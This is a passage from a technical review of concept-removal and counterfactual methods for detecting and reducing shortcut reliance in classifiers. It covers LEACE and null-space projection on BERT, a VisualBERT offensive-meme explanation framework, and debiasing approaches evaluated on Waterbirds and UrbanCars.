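The most direct check for redundancy is to remove suspected cues together as well as separately. For two cues, this means running the classifier on all four combinations, as in the first table. The number of combinations doubles with each further cue, reaching 1,024 for ten. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the set being tested. This search can miss a redundant pair because neither member has an effect on its own.

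*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) includes a joint test on ten models that receive text, video and sound. Corrupting the text alone lowered a normalised measure of accuracy by 22% on average, corrupting the video alone lowered it by 7%, and corrupting the sound alone had almost no effect. Corrupting two of the three made accuracy fall sharply. This fits redundancy, since one intact source may make up for the loss of another. But the second corruption may also have removed the last legitimate evidence for the answer, so the drop doesn't show that the models relied on a shortcut.

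A second check is to train new probes, including nonlinear ones, after the removal. In the experiments by Avitan and colleagues, new nonlinear probes still scored 18 to 19 points above the guessing baseline after LEACE. In the invented data, the hospital name alone allows 95% accuracy, so testing the probe only on films whose text names the hospital is more informative. If the probe can still rank marked films above unmarked ones there, some trace of the marker remains apart from the hospital name.

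A probe result at chance is somewhat suspect if a correlated feature seems to have survived. Avitan and colleagues removed gender from representations of short biographies. The strongest version of their method brought the gender probe to chance for 12 of 13 language models and lowered accuracy in predicting the person's profession by at most five points. The share of women differs between professions, so accurate predictions of profession should normally give some information about gender. Predicting gender from the predicted professions would be a useful extra test.

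The random-direction control from the previous section is a third check. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments in which Elazar and colleagues had used this control. The table shows how often BERT still identified the right word after removal. With nothing removed, it did so 94% of the time.

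| Property removed | Null-space projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 9% | 5% | 87% | 94% |
| Detailed part of speech | 15% | 5% | 71% | 94% |
| Broad part of speech | 73% | 90% | 90% | 94% |

For grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, null-space projection did less damage than deleting random directions, so the large drops it caused are not evidence that BERT uses these properties. In the original study, projection did more damage than random deletion for detailed parts of speech. Removing that property took 585 directions in the original study and 765 of BERT's 768 in the repeat. LEACE deleted at most 45 directions and did more damage than random deletion for all three properties.

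*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that results vary so much between random draws that a single draw can, by chance, make a relevant feature look irrelevant. Repeating the draw gives a range of results to compare with the measured effect. Even an effect clearly outside that range could still come from the concept's correlates, for the reason given in the previous section.

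Separating correlated concepts requires inputs that contain them in every combination. One can edit the films and texts so that each of the four combinations of marker and name appears equally often, with the same patients in each group. The table shows the average output on marked films minus the average output on unmarked films, before and after balancing.

| Classifier | Cues agree on 95% of films | Balanced films |
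|---|---|---|
| Marker only, σ(3A − 1.5) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Name only, σ(3B − 1.5) | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Redundant | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Additive | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The four classifiers look almost the same in the correlated data. Balancing the data shows that the marker doesn't affect the name-only classifier. The redundant and additive classifiers still have equal average effects, so telling them apart requires looking at the four outputs separately.

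Balanced inputs can only separate concepts that someone has thought of. If the hospital's films are also slightly darker than others, a classifier could recognise the hospital from their brightness. Removing both the marker and the name might then not change the classifier's output for those films, even if it uses both.

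## What did concept removal show in a classifier of offensive memes?

The removal experiments described so far mostly used text-only or image-only models. Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal (2024), in *Seeing Through VisualBERT*, applied concept removal to VisualBERT, a multimodal classifier that processes words and image regions together. They trained it to label memes from the Hateful Memes dataset as offensive or harmless. Their framework, which they present as a proof of concept, also tries to deal with recoverable concepts directly.

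The goal was to produce explanations that name ideas a meme implies without stating them. If no single word or image region in a racist meme is racist, a method that only scores words and regions can't give racism as the reason for a prediction. Asking a generative model for its reasons can also fail. GPT-3.5 classified a meme about the young, who "blow up so quickly", as harmless. When asked for a small edit that would make the meme offensive, it changed "blow up" to "grow up". In a new session, it classified the edited meme as harmless too. The paper shows four failures of this kind but doesn't measure how common they are.

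### A separate input for concepts

Three postgraduate students each built a list of distinct concepts from the memes. The researchers kept the list with the highest total similarity to the memes, as measured by the image-text model CLIP. Using a total favours longer lists if most similarities are positive. The chosen list has 18 concepts, including "holocaust", "nazism", "racism", "terrorism", "politics" and "funny". The annotators could see the training labels and had instructions to mark harmless memes as "funny", so that concept partly duplicates the label.

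Each concept has a vector of 768 numbers. For every meme, the framework computes a weighted sum of all 18 vectors,

*L* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₁₈*c*₁₈,

and VisualBERT receives *L* along with the words and image regions. To remove a concept, the researchers set its weight to zero and run the classifier again. The concept's individual effect is

|probability without the concept − probability with it|,

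where the probability is that of the predicted class. If removing "holocaust" lowers the probability of "offensive" from 0.90 to 0.75, its effect on that meme is 0.15.

This design can measure a concept's effect on the classification of a single meme, whereas amnesic probing and CausaLM measure a concept's importance over a whole dataset. It also needs no probe to find the concept's direction, because the researchers supplied the vector. But the effects were measured in a classifier built with this extra input, so they can't explain how an ordinary VisualBERT behaves. Setting the weight of "holocaust" to zero also doesn't remove any reference to the Holocaust from the meme's words and picture.

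The absolute value doesn't show the direction of the effect. If removing "funny" raises the probability of "offensive" from 0.90 to 0.98, its effect is 0.08, even though "funny" had been lowering that probability.

### How the classifier weighs the concepts

Each weight has a static part, which is the same for every meme, and a dynamic part, which depends on the meme's text. The framework computes the dynamic part by a procedure called dynamic routing:

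1. Measure how well each word's vector matches each concept's vector, and convert the word's 18 matches into shares that add up to 1.
2. For each concept, transform the word vectors and average them, giving more influence to words with a larger share for that concept.
3. Take the length *s* of this average and use *s*²/(1 + *s*²) as the dynamic weight. A length of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.2, and a length of 3 gives 0.9.

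These steps don't use the picture, so the text "Love the way you smell today" gets the same concept weights over a skunk as over roses, although only the picture determines whether the meme is insulting. In the training that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe, the weights only have to help predict the label, and no term rewards a high weight for "holocaust" on memes that annotators linked to the Holocaust.

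Since the words and picture often contain enough information to classify a meme, the classifier could ignore *L*. The researchers use gradient reversal to discourage this. One extra classifier tries to predict the label from VisualBERT's output for the meme without *L*, and another tries to predict it from *L* alone. The reversed training signal pushes the model to make both fail, while the main classifier learns to predict the label from VisualBERT's output for the meme and *L* together. If this works, neither source is enough by itself and the classifier has to combine them. Some of the measured reliance on concepts then comes from this training, and a classifier trained normally might not show it.

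### De-confounding

After "holocaust" is gone from the sum, the vectors for "nazism" and "genocide" may still reveal it. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call their remedy de-confounding:

1. For each concept, compute the sum *L* without it.
2. Train a linear map *R* that turns each of these 18 sums into the vector of the missing concept.
3. Find the null space of *R*, which contains all the vectors that *R* turns into zero.
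4. Project every concept vector onto this null space, and use the projected vectors from then on.

They prove that *R* can no longer rebuild any concept. If *P* is the projection, the new sums are the old ones multiplied by *P*. Since *P* only produces vectors in the null space of *R*, *RP* = 0, and *R* outputs zero for every new sum.

The theorem is correct, but it covers only the map that the researchers trained before the projection. An independent check, which is not in the paper, shows that a new map may still succeed, because projection preserves linear relations. For example, if the "holocaust" vector equals 0.7 times the "nazism" vector plus 0.3 times the "genocide" vector, the same equation holds for the projected vectors.

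VisualBERT receives only the sum of the vectors, so the recipe alone doesn't settle whether a concept is recoverable from that sum. An invented example with two concepts, each with a weight of 1, shows that it can be:

| | Holocaust | Nazism |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| After projection | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

When "holocaust" is removed, the sum is just the "nazism" vector, and vice versa. The map

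*R*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) = (*b*, *a*, *b*, *a*)

turns each original vector into the other. It uses only the first two numbers, so the projection sets those to zero and *R* fails, as the theorem promises. But the new map (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) → (0, 0, *d*, *c*) turns each projected vector into the other perfectly.

The same can happen with 18 concepts. Eighteen vectors of 768 numbers can easily be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the projected vectors are still independent and no weight is zero, the 18 sums for a given meme are independent too. A linear map can then rebuild every missing concept exactly.

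Null-space projection needs repeated rounds for a similar reason, and even then it prevents only linear classifiers from recovering the concept. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85% accuracy. VisualBERT is a much larger nonlinear network, so it may also be able to recover a concept removed this way.

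Repeating the projection in the example would delete the other two numbers as well, leaving nothing of either concept. This can even happen in one round. A map that averages the two copies,

(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) → ((*b* + *d*)/2, (*a* + *c*)/2, (*b* + *d*)/2, (*a* + *c*)/2),

also rebuilds both original vectors perfectly, but projecting onto its null space reduces both to zero. The theorem would still hold, and every concept would have an effect of zero. The outcome of de-confounding can thus depend on which of several equally accurate maps the training happens to find.

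Recovering the "holocaust" vector with the map also gives no information about a particular meme, because the vector is the same for every meme. The more important question is whether the classifier can still tell that a meme involves the Holocaust. If the weights of "holocaust" and "nazism" usually rise together, a large "nazism" component in the remaining sum is still a clue. De-confounding has no step designed to break this correlation.

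### Do the measured concepts match human judgement?

The researchers split 8,500 memes into 7,840 for training and 660 for testing, using one random seed. The classifier reached an F1 score of 70.36% on the test memes. They note that this is higher than the scores of some of the dataset's original benchmark models, but those models used a different test set. They report no result for a plain VisualBERT on the same split, so the effect of the concept input on performance is unknown.

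To judge the explanations, the researchers had annotators choose the relevant concepts for each offensive test meme. They then ranked the 18 concepts by measured effect and calculated recall, the share of the annotators' concepts that appeared in the top five. They also ranked the concepts with six attribution methods, which score inputs by how the output responds to them. The table includes two of these methods.

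| Version of the framework | Measured effect | Saliency | DeepLIFTSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No dynamic routing | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| No gradient reversal | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| No de-confounding | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The paper doesn't compare these scores with chance. Picking 5 of the 18 concepts at random would find each relevant concept with probability 5/18, so the expected recall is 0.28. Excluding "funny", which never applies to offensive memes, would raise it to 5/17, or 0.29. The full framework's recall is slightly below chance.

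The difference from chance is too small to mean much. With 250 offensive test memes and three or four relevant concepts for each, random picks would usually give an average recall between about 0.25 and 0.31, a range that includes both 0.26 and 0.30. Dynamic routing and gradient reversal raise recall, but only from below chance to about chance, and one seed isn't enough to tell whether that improvement would recur.

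A fixed list of concepts might do much better. The five most common concepts apart from "funny" are "indecency", "holocaust", "nazism", "extremism" and "immigration". They account for 2,737 of the 5,712 concept annotations other than "funny", so naming these five for every meme would recover about 48% of the annotations if the test memes had the same frequencies. Recall can therefore be high even if an explanation doesn't depend on the meme, although the 48% pools all memes and isn't exactly comparable with the recall in the table, which is an average over memes.

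Bandyopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that recall is better without de-confounding. One of their two arguments for the step is that it is right in principle, because a representation isn't a true counterfactual if the removed concept can be recovered from it. This is too strict for a fixed effect, which is the effect of changing "holocaust" while "nazism" stays, because it doesn't matter then that the missing concept can be recovered from "nazism". To measure the effect of the whole cluster, one could set the weights of "holocaust", "nazism" and "genocide" to zero together, which is easy in this framework. Testing every pair of concepts would take 153 extra runs per meme.

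They also argue that, without de-confounding, a few concepts dominated the top positions whatever the meme. With it, all 18 concepts had similar average effects, which they interpret as a lack of bias. However, there is no reason to expect equal effects from concepts as different as "indecency" (831 memes) and "international relations" (88). The averages could also be similar because the projection removed most of what distinguished the concepts. Recall is not clearly above chance, as it should be if the effects still varied correctly from meme to meme.

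The paper's example of a correct prediction made for the right reason has the same weakness. Annotators chose "holocaust", "nazism", "genocide" and "extremism" for an offensive meme. The five concepts with the largest measured effects were "violence", "holocaust", "nazism", "anti-Muslim" and "terrorism", which include two of the annotators' four. A random list of five concepts would include at least two of those four about 30% of the time.

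For an antisemitic meme that the classifier also labelled correctly, the top five concepts were "international relations", "immoral", "anti-Muslim", "politics" and "misogynistic". None was relevant, and the researchers conclude that the classifier was right for the wrong reason. But the list could equally have misidentified the concepts the classifier used. If four concepts were relevant, a random list of five would include none of them 23% of the time.

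### Comparison with attribution methods

The researchers also used their measured effects to judge the attribution methods. For each meme, they calculated the rank correlation between the concepts ordered by measured effect and the concepts ordered by the attribution method, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They then trained a simple classifier to predict VisualBERT's answer from the ordered concepts alone.

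| Ranking method | Rank correlation with measured effects | F1 for predicting VisualBERT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.916 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.014 | 0.45 |
| Input × Gradient | −0.002 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.002 | 0.65 |
| DeepLIFTSHAP | −0.005 | 0.68 |
| Measured effect | 1 | 0.46 |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that attribution methods don't guarantee causality and that simple methods agree with causal effects better than complex ones. Only one method, saliency, supports the second claim. They also class Input × Gradient as simple, but its correlation with causal effects is practically zero.

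The low correlations could arise partly because the measured effects are absolute values, while attribution methods other than saliency normally give positive scores to features that raise the output and negative scores to those that lower it. A concept that strongly lowers the output would then rank near the top by measured effect and near the bottom by attribution. Saliency usually avoids this mismatch because it measures only the size of the output's response to a small change in the input. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers took absolute values of the attribution scores before ranking.

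The correlation of 0.025 is also weak evidence about whether Integrated Gradients can measure causal effects when set up to do so, for a reason given in an appendix to the paper. Integrated Gradients follows the output as an input changes gradually from a baseline to its actual value, and its scores add up to the total change in output. If the baseline is zero and one concept changes at a time, that concept's score is the change in output from adding it, which equals the measured effect apart from the sign. The researchers instead treated all the concepts as one input, as people usually do, and used random baselines. They also computed the attributions without de-confounding, which may have lowered the agreement further.

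They argue, fairly, that the last column shouldn't count against their measure, because a concept can cause a prediction without forming a pattern that another classifier can learn. But the column can't support the measure either, and without planted concepts whose effects are known, there is no independent evidence that the ranking is correct.

### Concepts left in the words and the picture

In the appendix, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also answer the objection that a removed concept is still present in the meme itself. They say that gradient reversal prevents the classifier from telling whether a meme is offensive from its text and image alone, so it has to rely on the explicit concepts.

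However, a representation can contain information about the concept even when it contains none about the class. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 memes are offensive, and that 100 of the offensive ones and none of the harmless ones are about the Holocaust. If the representation marks these 100 memes and 100 harmless ones, half of the marked memes are offensive, and so are half of the 800 unmarked ones, so the mark gives no information about the class. But 50% of the marked memes are about the Holocaust, compared with 10% of all memes, and among offensive memes the mark identifies the Holocaust ones perfectly.

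The main classifier could combine such a mark with evidence from the remaining concepts. It also receives the output that VisualBERT produces for the meme and *L* together, and training favors outputs that indicate the class. Gradient reversal applies to a separate output, computed without *L*.

Even the class may not be fully hidden. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text models against a classifier that tried to detect attributes of the author. That classifier ended at chance, but a new one trained on the finished representations did substantially better. The meme paper reports no similar test of VisualBERT's output for memes without *L*, either for the class or for any of the 18 concepts, though such tests would be easy to run.

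### Six errors

The researchers used the measured effects to explain six mistakes by the classifier. It labelled the first three memes below as offensive although they were harmless, and the last three as harmless although they were offensive.

| Meme | Five concepts with the largest effects | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions "Mohammed" | Anti-Muslim, terrorism, genocide, violence, adult | Dataset bias |
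| Refers to blackness, without racism | Violence, racism, genocide, anti-Muslim, holocaust | Dataset bias |
| Contains the word "Jew" | Violence, genocide, terrorism, extremism, nazism | Too little context |
| Offensive wordplay about the cartoon character SpongeBob | Indecency, holocaust, funny, immigration, racism | Missing background knowledge |
| Offensive text over an unrelated funny picture | Holocaust, violence, gore, nazism, funny | Conflict between text and image |
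| Sexual remark over a violent picture | Misogynistic, gore, holocaust, extremism, nazism | Dataset bias and conflict between text and image |

The "Mohammed" case looks like a typical text shortcut. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues say that the name alone led the classifier to label the meme offensive. The listed concepts fit that explanation but don't test it. One could test it by replacing the name with another and rerunning the classifier, as Kumari and colleagues did when they changed "dishwasher" to "pot". The other suggested causes are also interpretations of the lists and the memes.

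In the last row, all five concepts suggest an offensive meme, yet the classifier classified it as harmless. The concepts may have raised the probability of "offensive", in which case they can't explain the mistake, or they may have lowered it, which would mean the classifier strangely treated them as evidence that the meme was harmless. The reported effects can't distinguish these cases because they are absolute values, without signs.

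### Later work

The same three researchers and a new colleague took a different approach in *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025). They left a trained classifier unchanged and taught GPT-2, a small language model, to write a sentence explaining each prediction. GPT-2 starts from the classifier's joint vector for the image and text.

To tie the sentences to how the classifier works, they use interchange interventions, which means they run two memes through the classifier's final layers and replace some of the neurons' values for one meme with those from the other. They make the same swap in a copy of those layers that receives the language model's output, and train the two versions to respond alike. With this method, they don't need to list concepts or remove one.

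On ordinary memes, the explainer's predicted class agreed almost perfectly with VisualBERT's, with an F1 score of 99.4%. The researchers then changed the joint vectors to flip VisualBERT's prediction. Only 55.6% of the resulting explanations contained a usable class, and the F1 score on those was 47.9%. Without interchange training, the figures were 41.4% and 40.1%. The training helped, but the explanations still didn't reliably predict how the classifier would respond to a change.

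The explanations could also name the wrong concept. VisualBERT classified one antisemitic meme correctly, but the explanation was that the meme promotes stereotypes about Muslims. Either the classifier had confused the two groups or the language model had written a familiar phrase, possibly learned from the GPT-4o explanations in its training data. In a question-answering example, a classifier based on Qwen-VL answered that a storm was going on, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest that this reveals a shortcut. Running the classifier on a colour version of the picture would test that suggestion.

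Xu, Wang and colleagues write in *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) that people were by then widely using large multimodal language models to detect hateful memes, and increasingly to explain the decisions. Their method first gathers background knowledge about a meme, which VisualBERT seemed to lack in the SpongeBob case. In *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025), a multimodal model writes an interpretation of the meme, and a classifier then uses both the interpretation and the meme.

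Concept bottleneck models are closer to the 2024 framework. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies one to text-only hate speech. A language model describes each text using a set of readable concepts, and the classifier receives only this description. If a concept is set to zero, the classifier therefore cannot recover it from the original text, although it may still be able to infer it from the other concepts.

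## Do counterfactual interventions make a classifier more robust?

Researchers can use the edits that measure a classifier's reliance on a concept to reduce that reliance as well. They can add edited examples to the training data, penalise reliance during training, or correct the classifier while it makes a prediction. These remedies compete with three simpler methods that use no counterfactuals:

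- Group reweighting (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss.
- Last-layer retraining keeps the encoder and fits a new classification head to a small set in which all groups are equally common.
- Just Train Twice trains one classifier, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong.

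The first two need examples for which the suspect concept is already labelled, and Just Train Twice needs some to choose its settings.

Most comparisons use two image datasets, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In Waterbirds, the background is correlated with the kind of bird. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to contain two shortcuts. The task is to recognise a car's body type, which is correlated with both the background and an object near the car. The two classes have 4,000 training images each, so only the shortcuts are unbalanced. Apart from the memes and the question-answering method below, all the results are for image-only classifiers.

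### Training on edited examples

Adding an edited copy of every training example can break a correlation. If we copy each of the 1,000 X-rays in the invented set, switch the marker on the copy and keep the label, the resulting 2,000 X-rays contain 500 of each combination of marker and diagnosis, so the marker no longer predicts the diagnosis. Unlike reweighting, this works even if the original data contain no exceptions to the correlation. But we have to know which concept to edit, and the edit must not change the diagnosis.

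Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested how much the quality of the edits matters. Waterbirds images are composites, so one can paste the same bird onto a different background without error. The training also penalised differences between the classifier's outputs for an image and its edited copy. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
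| Standard | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% |
| Group reweighting | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% |

Exact edits beat the best simpler method by 1.8 percentage points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on UrbanCars. AI models made the generated edits by comparing the classifier's mistakes with its most confident correct answers, picking out concepts that might be responsible, and editing the photographs accordingly. These edits did better than standard training but worse than group reweighting. The image editor almost never damaged the bird or car, but only 14 to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had actually changed the background type.

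Results on other datasets were mixed. For recognising blond hair, where gender is the shortcut, using generated edits gave 42.8% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 44.8% for standard training and 89.9% for last-layer retraining. On the harder version of Spawrious, a dataset of dogs in different surroundings, it gave 46.5%, slightly more than the 44.1% for last-layer retraining.

An edit can also make a classifier less robust if it changes the core feature but keeps the label. Alavi measured this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. When the edits changed only the background, worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% after Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the training images and kept the old label. Those images weaken the correlation between the bird and the label, so the classifier relies more on the watermark. When the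 edits changed both the background and the watermark, the classifier had no watermark correlation to rely on, and a 10% rate of faulty edits lowered accuracy only from 98.2% to 85.9%.

Singh, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Labels or Input?*, applied counterfactual interventions to the Hateful Memes dataset. They selected memes with a hateful caption over a harmless picture. A language model then wrote a neutral caption to suit the picture, and an image generator produced a new meme with that caption on a similar background. This gave 2,479 harmless memes to add to the training set.

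The CLIP-based multimodal classifier improved from 47.7% to 51.8% in weighted F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. Its accuracy barely changed, from 58.3% to 58.6%. A classifier that gave every meme the same label and was right 58% of the time would have a weighted F1 of about 43%, so the original classifier may have been close to doing that. If so, the higher score shows that it chose the less common label more often, not necessarily that it relied less on a shortcut. The text-only RoBERTa model gained 5.4 points in F1 but lost 1.8 points in accuracy.

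Like the benign text confounders described earlier, these memes block shortcuts based on the picture but not those based on the text. They may also introduce a new shortcut. Singh and colleagues deliberately avoided generating hateful content, so every generated meme is harmless, and a classifier could learn to label a meme harmless because its picture looks generated.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut. The method divides an image into regions and searches for those whose removal most favours a competing class, for example "coot" over "goose". It keeps a selection only if the classifier still gives the right answer but by a smaller margin. It then fills these regions with a mixture of blurred and averaged colours and trains the classifier on the result with the original label, so that it might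 learn from the remaining evidence.

With a CLIP encoder, filling in image regions chosen by counterfactual search raised accuracy from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet photographs, and from 31.6% to 49.7% on artistic images of the same kinds of object. Only 3.1 points of the gain on artistic images came from choosing the regions by counterfactual search, while the other 14.9 came from the way they were filled. ResNet-101 gained just 1.6 points on the artistic images and nothing on the photographs.

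Artistic images test a classifier's robustness to changes in style, not to reversed correlations. The method also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. If the classifier recognises geese by their heads, the method will blur the heads, and the remaining evidence may include the lake. Training on such images could strengthen a background shortcut.

### Penalising the wrong evidence

Explanation-guided learning uses an outline of the object to tell the training process where the evidence should be. In its usual form, it minimises

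classification loss + λ × (disagreement between explanation and outline),

where the explanation is typically a map of how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether such penalties change what a classifier relies on. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. Some of their training objectives penalised explanations that highlighted areas outside the clothing. For another, they used the clothing's outline to edit the data and also trained the classifier on the clothing alone.

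Training on the clothing alone improved accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the shortcut no longer predicted the class. The penalties on explanations improved it by at most 1.6 points, although they moved up to 14 percentage points more of the explanation onto the clothing.

An explanation that measures the response to a tiny change can miss a concept that affects the score, because removing the concept may have a different effect. Suppose a marker of brightness *b* adds min(1, 2*b*) to the score for "abnormal". At full brightness (*b* = 1), dimming the marker slightly doesn't change the score, so the explanation gives the marker no importance, even though erasing it would lower the score by 1.

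The corner square was easy to suppress, and so was the background when it was strongly correlated with the class, because isolating the clothing removes both. Colour casts were harder because they also tint the clothing. A hospital marker should therefore be easier to suppress than a brightness difference between two hospitals' X-ray machines. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the same test images. They compared the objectives with ordinary training, not with group reweighting.

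### When concept and label always coincide

As explained earlier, reweighting can't help if bird and background match in every training image. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, address this case with a method called reliance shaping. They find the direction in the representation that corresponds to the concept and penalise the classifier for responding to it. In its simplest form, the method minimises

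classification loss + λ × (slope of the class score along the concept direction)².

In the earlier example, the marker always matched the diagnosis. For the score *w*₁ × core + *w*₂ × concept, the slope along the concept is *w*₂, so the penalty is λ*w*₂². This is smallest when *w*₂ = 0, and the findings are still enough to classify every film. The penalty therefore favours a classifier that ignores the marker, which the labels alone don't do.

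To find the background direction, Fel and colleagues put each of 64 birds on a land and a water background and averaged the differences between the two images' vectors. They didn't need to know the kind of bird. They then trained on 2,066 other images in which bird and background always matched. Standard training reached 51.6% accuracy in the worst group, while different versions of the penalty on the last layer reached 93% to 97.7%, about as good as training on balanced data. The method still needs some mismatched images, because each pair includes a bird on the wrong background. With labels for those birds, researchers could also use the images to retrain the last layer.

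The concept direction must be accurate and up to date. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed, the encoder began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. They then recalculated the penalised direction from the same pairs every 100 training steps. In an experiment with a frozen encoder, using the average difference within pairs as the direction gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, while using a trained probe's direction gave about 80%. This fits the earlier finding that a probe can detect a concept partly through other features.

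Another test of the method used 1,152 chest X-rays for training, in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. In the worst group, the classifier scored 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with balanced data. Penalising the drain direction closed most of this gap.

Another version did not require anyone to name the drain in advance. A language model flagged features extracted from the encoder as not being evidence of a collapsed lung, including drains, electrode leads and text at the edge of the film. Penalising up to eight directions based on these features matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases. However, the test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The procedure also still used some drain labels, because the researchers chose its settings using labels for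 another 100 patients.

### Subtracting the effect of the question

Another remedy leaves the shortcut in the model and removes its contribution from each prediction. An early example is *Counterfactual VQA* (2021), a method for the language priors described earlier. The model has one branch that receives only the question and another that combines it with the image. Let S(*q*, *v*) be the score of an answer given question *q* and image *v*, and let an asterisk mean that the model gets a constant in place of that input. The method calculates

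total effect = S(*q*, *v*) − S(*q*\*, *v*\*)

direct effect of the question = S(*q*, *v*\*) − S(*q*\*, *v*\*)

and subtracts the second from the first, which leaves S(*q*, *v*) − S(*q*, *v*\*). In the terms that Hasić and colleagues use, this keeps the image's contribution and the interaction but drops the text's own contribution.

Here is an invented example for the question "What sport is this?" and a picture of a skier:

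| Answer | Question and image | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Skiing | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The subtraction changes the highest-scoring answer from "tennis" to "skiing". This requires knowing that the shortcut comes from the question, but it doesn't require edited images or group labels.

The subtraction also discards useful information. Suppose a blurred photograph of a tennis match gives scores of 3.0 for "tennis" and 1.5 for "skiing". Subtracting the same question scores leaves 0.5 and 1.0, so the classifier's answer changes from "tennis" to "skiing", which is wrong. For memes, if a caption is hateful with any picture, the method would remove part of the evidence the caption provides.

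### Correcting the representation at the right layer

Removing a cue from the image before classification seems the most direct correction. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, instead tested at which layers the cue's influence can still be removed inside the network. They ran the classifier on an image with the cue and on a matching image without it. At one layer, they replaced the vectors at the cue's location in the first run with those from the second, then ran the remaining layers. They repeated this separately for each layer.

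Their withdrawability score is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes:

(original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

They also measured locality, the share of the total difference between the two runs' vectors that remains at the cue's original location. In this invented example, the class score is 4.0 with the cue and 1.0 without it.

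| Layer | Score after replacement | Withdrawability | Locality | (1 − locality) × withdrawability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Late | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

At the middle layer, the cue has already spread to other locations, but replacing the vectors at the original location still undoes 90% of its effect. At the late layer, the same replacement undoes only 10%. Wang and Lu found that locality fell before withdrawability in 80% to 89% of the cases they examined. They use the term "lock-in" for the stage after withdrawability has stayed low for several layers. Lock-in typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

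Some loss of withdrawability is inevitable in a standard vision transformer, one of the two kinds of network tested. It makes its final prediction from a separate summary vector that the test never replaces, so replacing anything else at the last layer can't change the prediction. The informative findings are how early the loss occurs and that repairs work less well after it. The best correction made before withdrawability was lost gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best one made afterward.

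Their repair method, Evidence Reset, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains two small additions. The first uses the image and a mask of the cue to select a layer to correct, or none. It is trained to select the layer before lock-in with the highest value in the last column of the table above. The second blanks out the vectors at the cue's location in the chosen layer and reconstructs them from their surroundings. It is trained to reproduce the vectors from the image without the cue. After training, the method still needs the mask but not the cue-free image.

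The results below are averages over two kinds of network.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, average | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.8% | 75.8% | 94.7% | 47.7% |
| Group reweighting | 95.0% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 96.1% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 66.2% |
| Cue removed from the input | 94.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 63.8% |
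| Reset at the best fixed layer | 96.0% | 91.4% | 94.3% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 96.3% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 77.3% |

Evidence Reset had the highest worst-group accuracy and lost little average accuracy. Choosing the layer separately for each image accounts for 2.4 points of its advantage on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars, since the fixed-layer version is otherwise the same. The comparison with group reweighting is less even because that method needs group labels during training, while Evidence Reset needs pairs of images during training and a mask for every new image.

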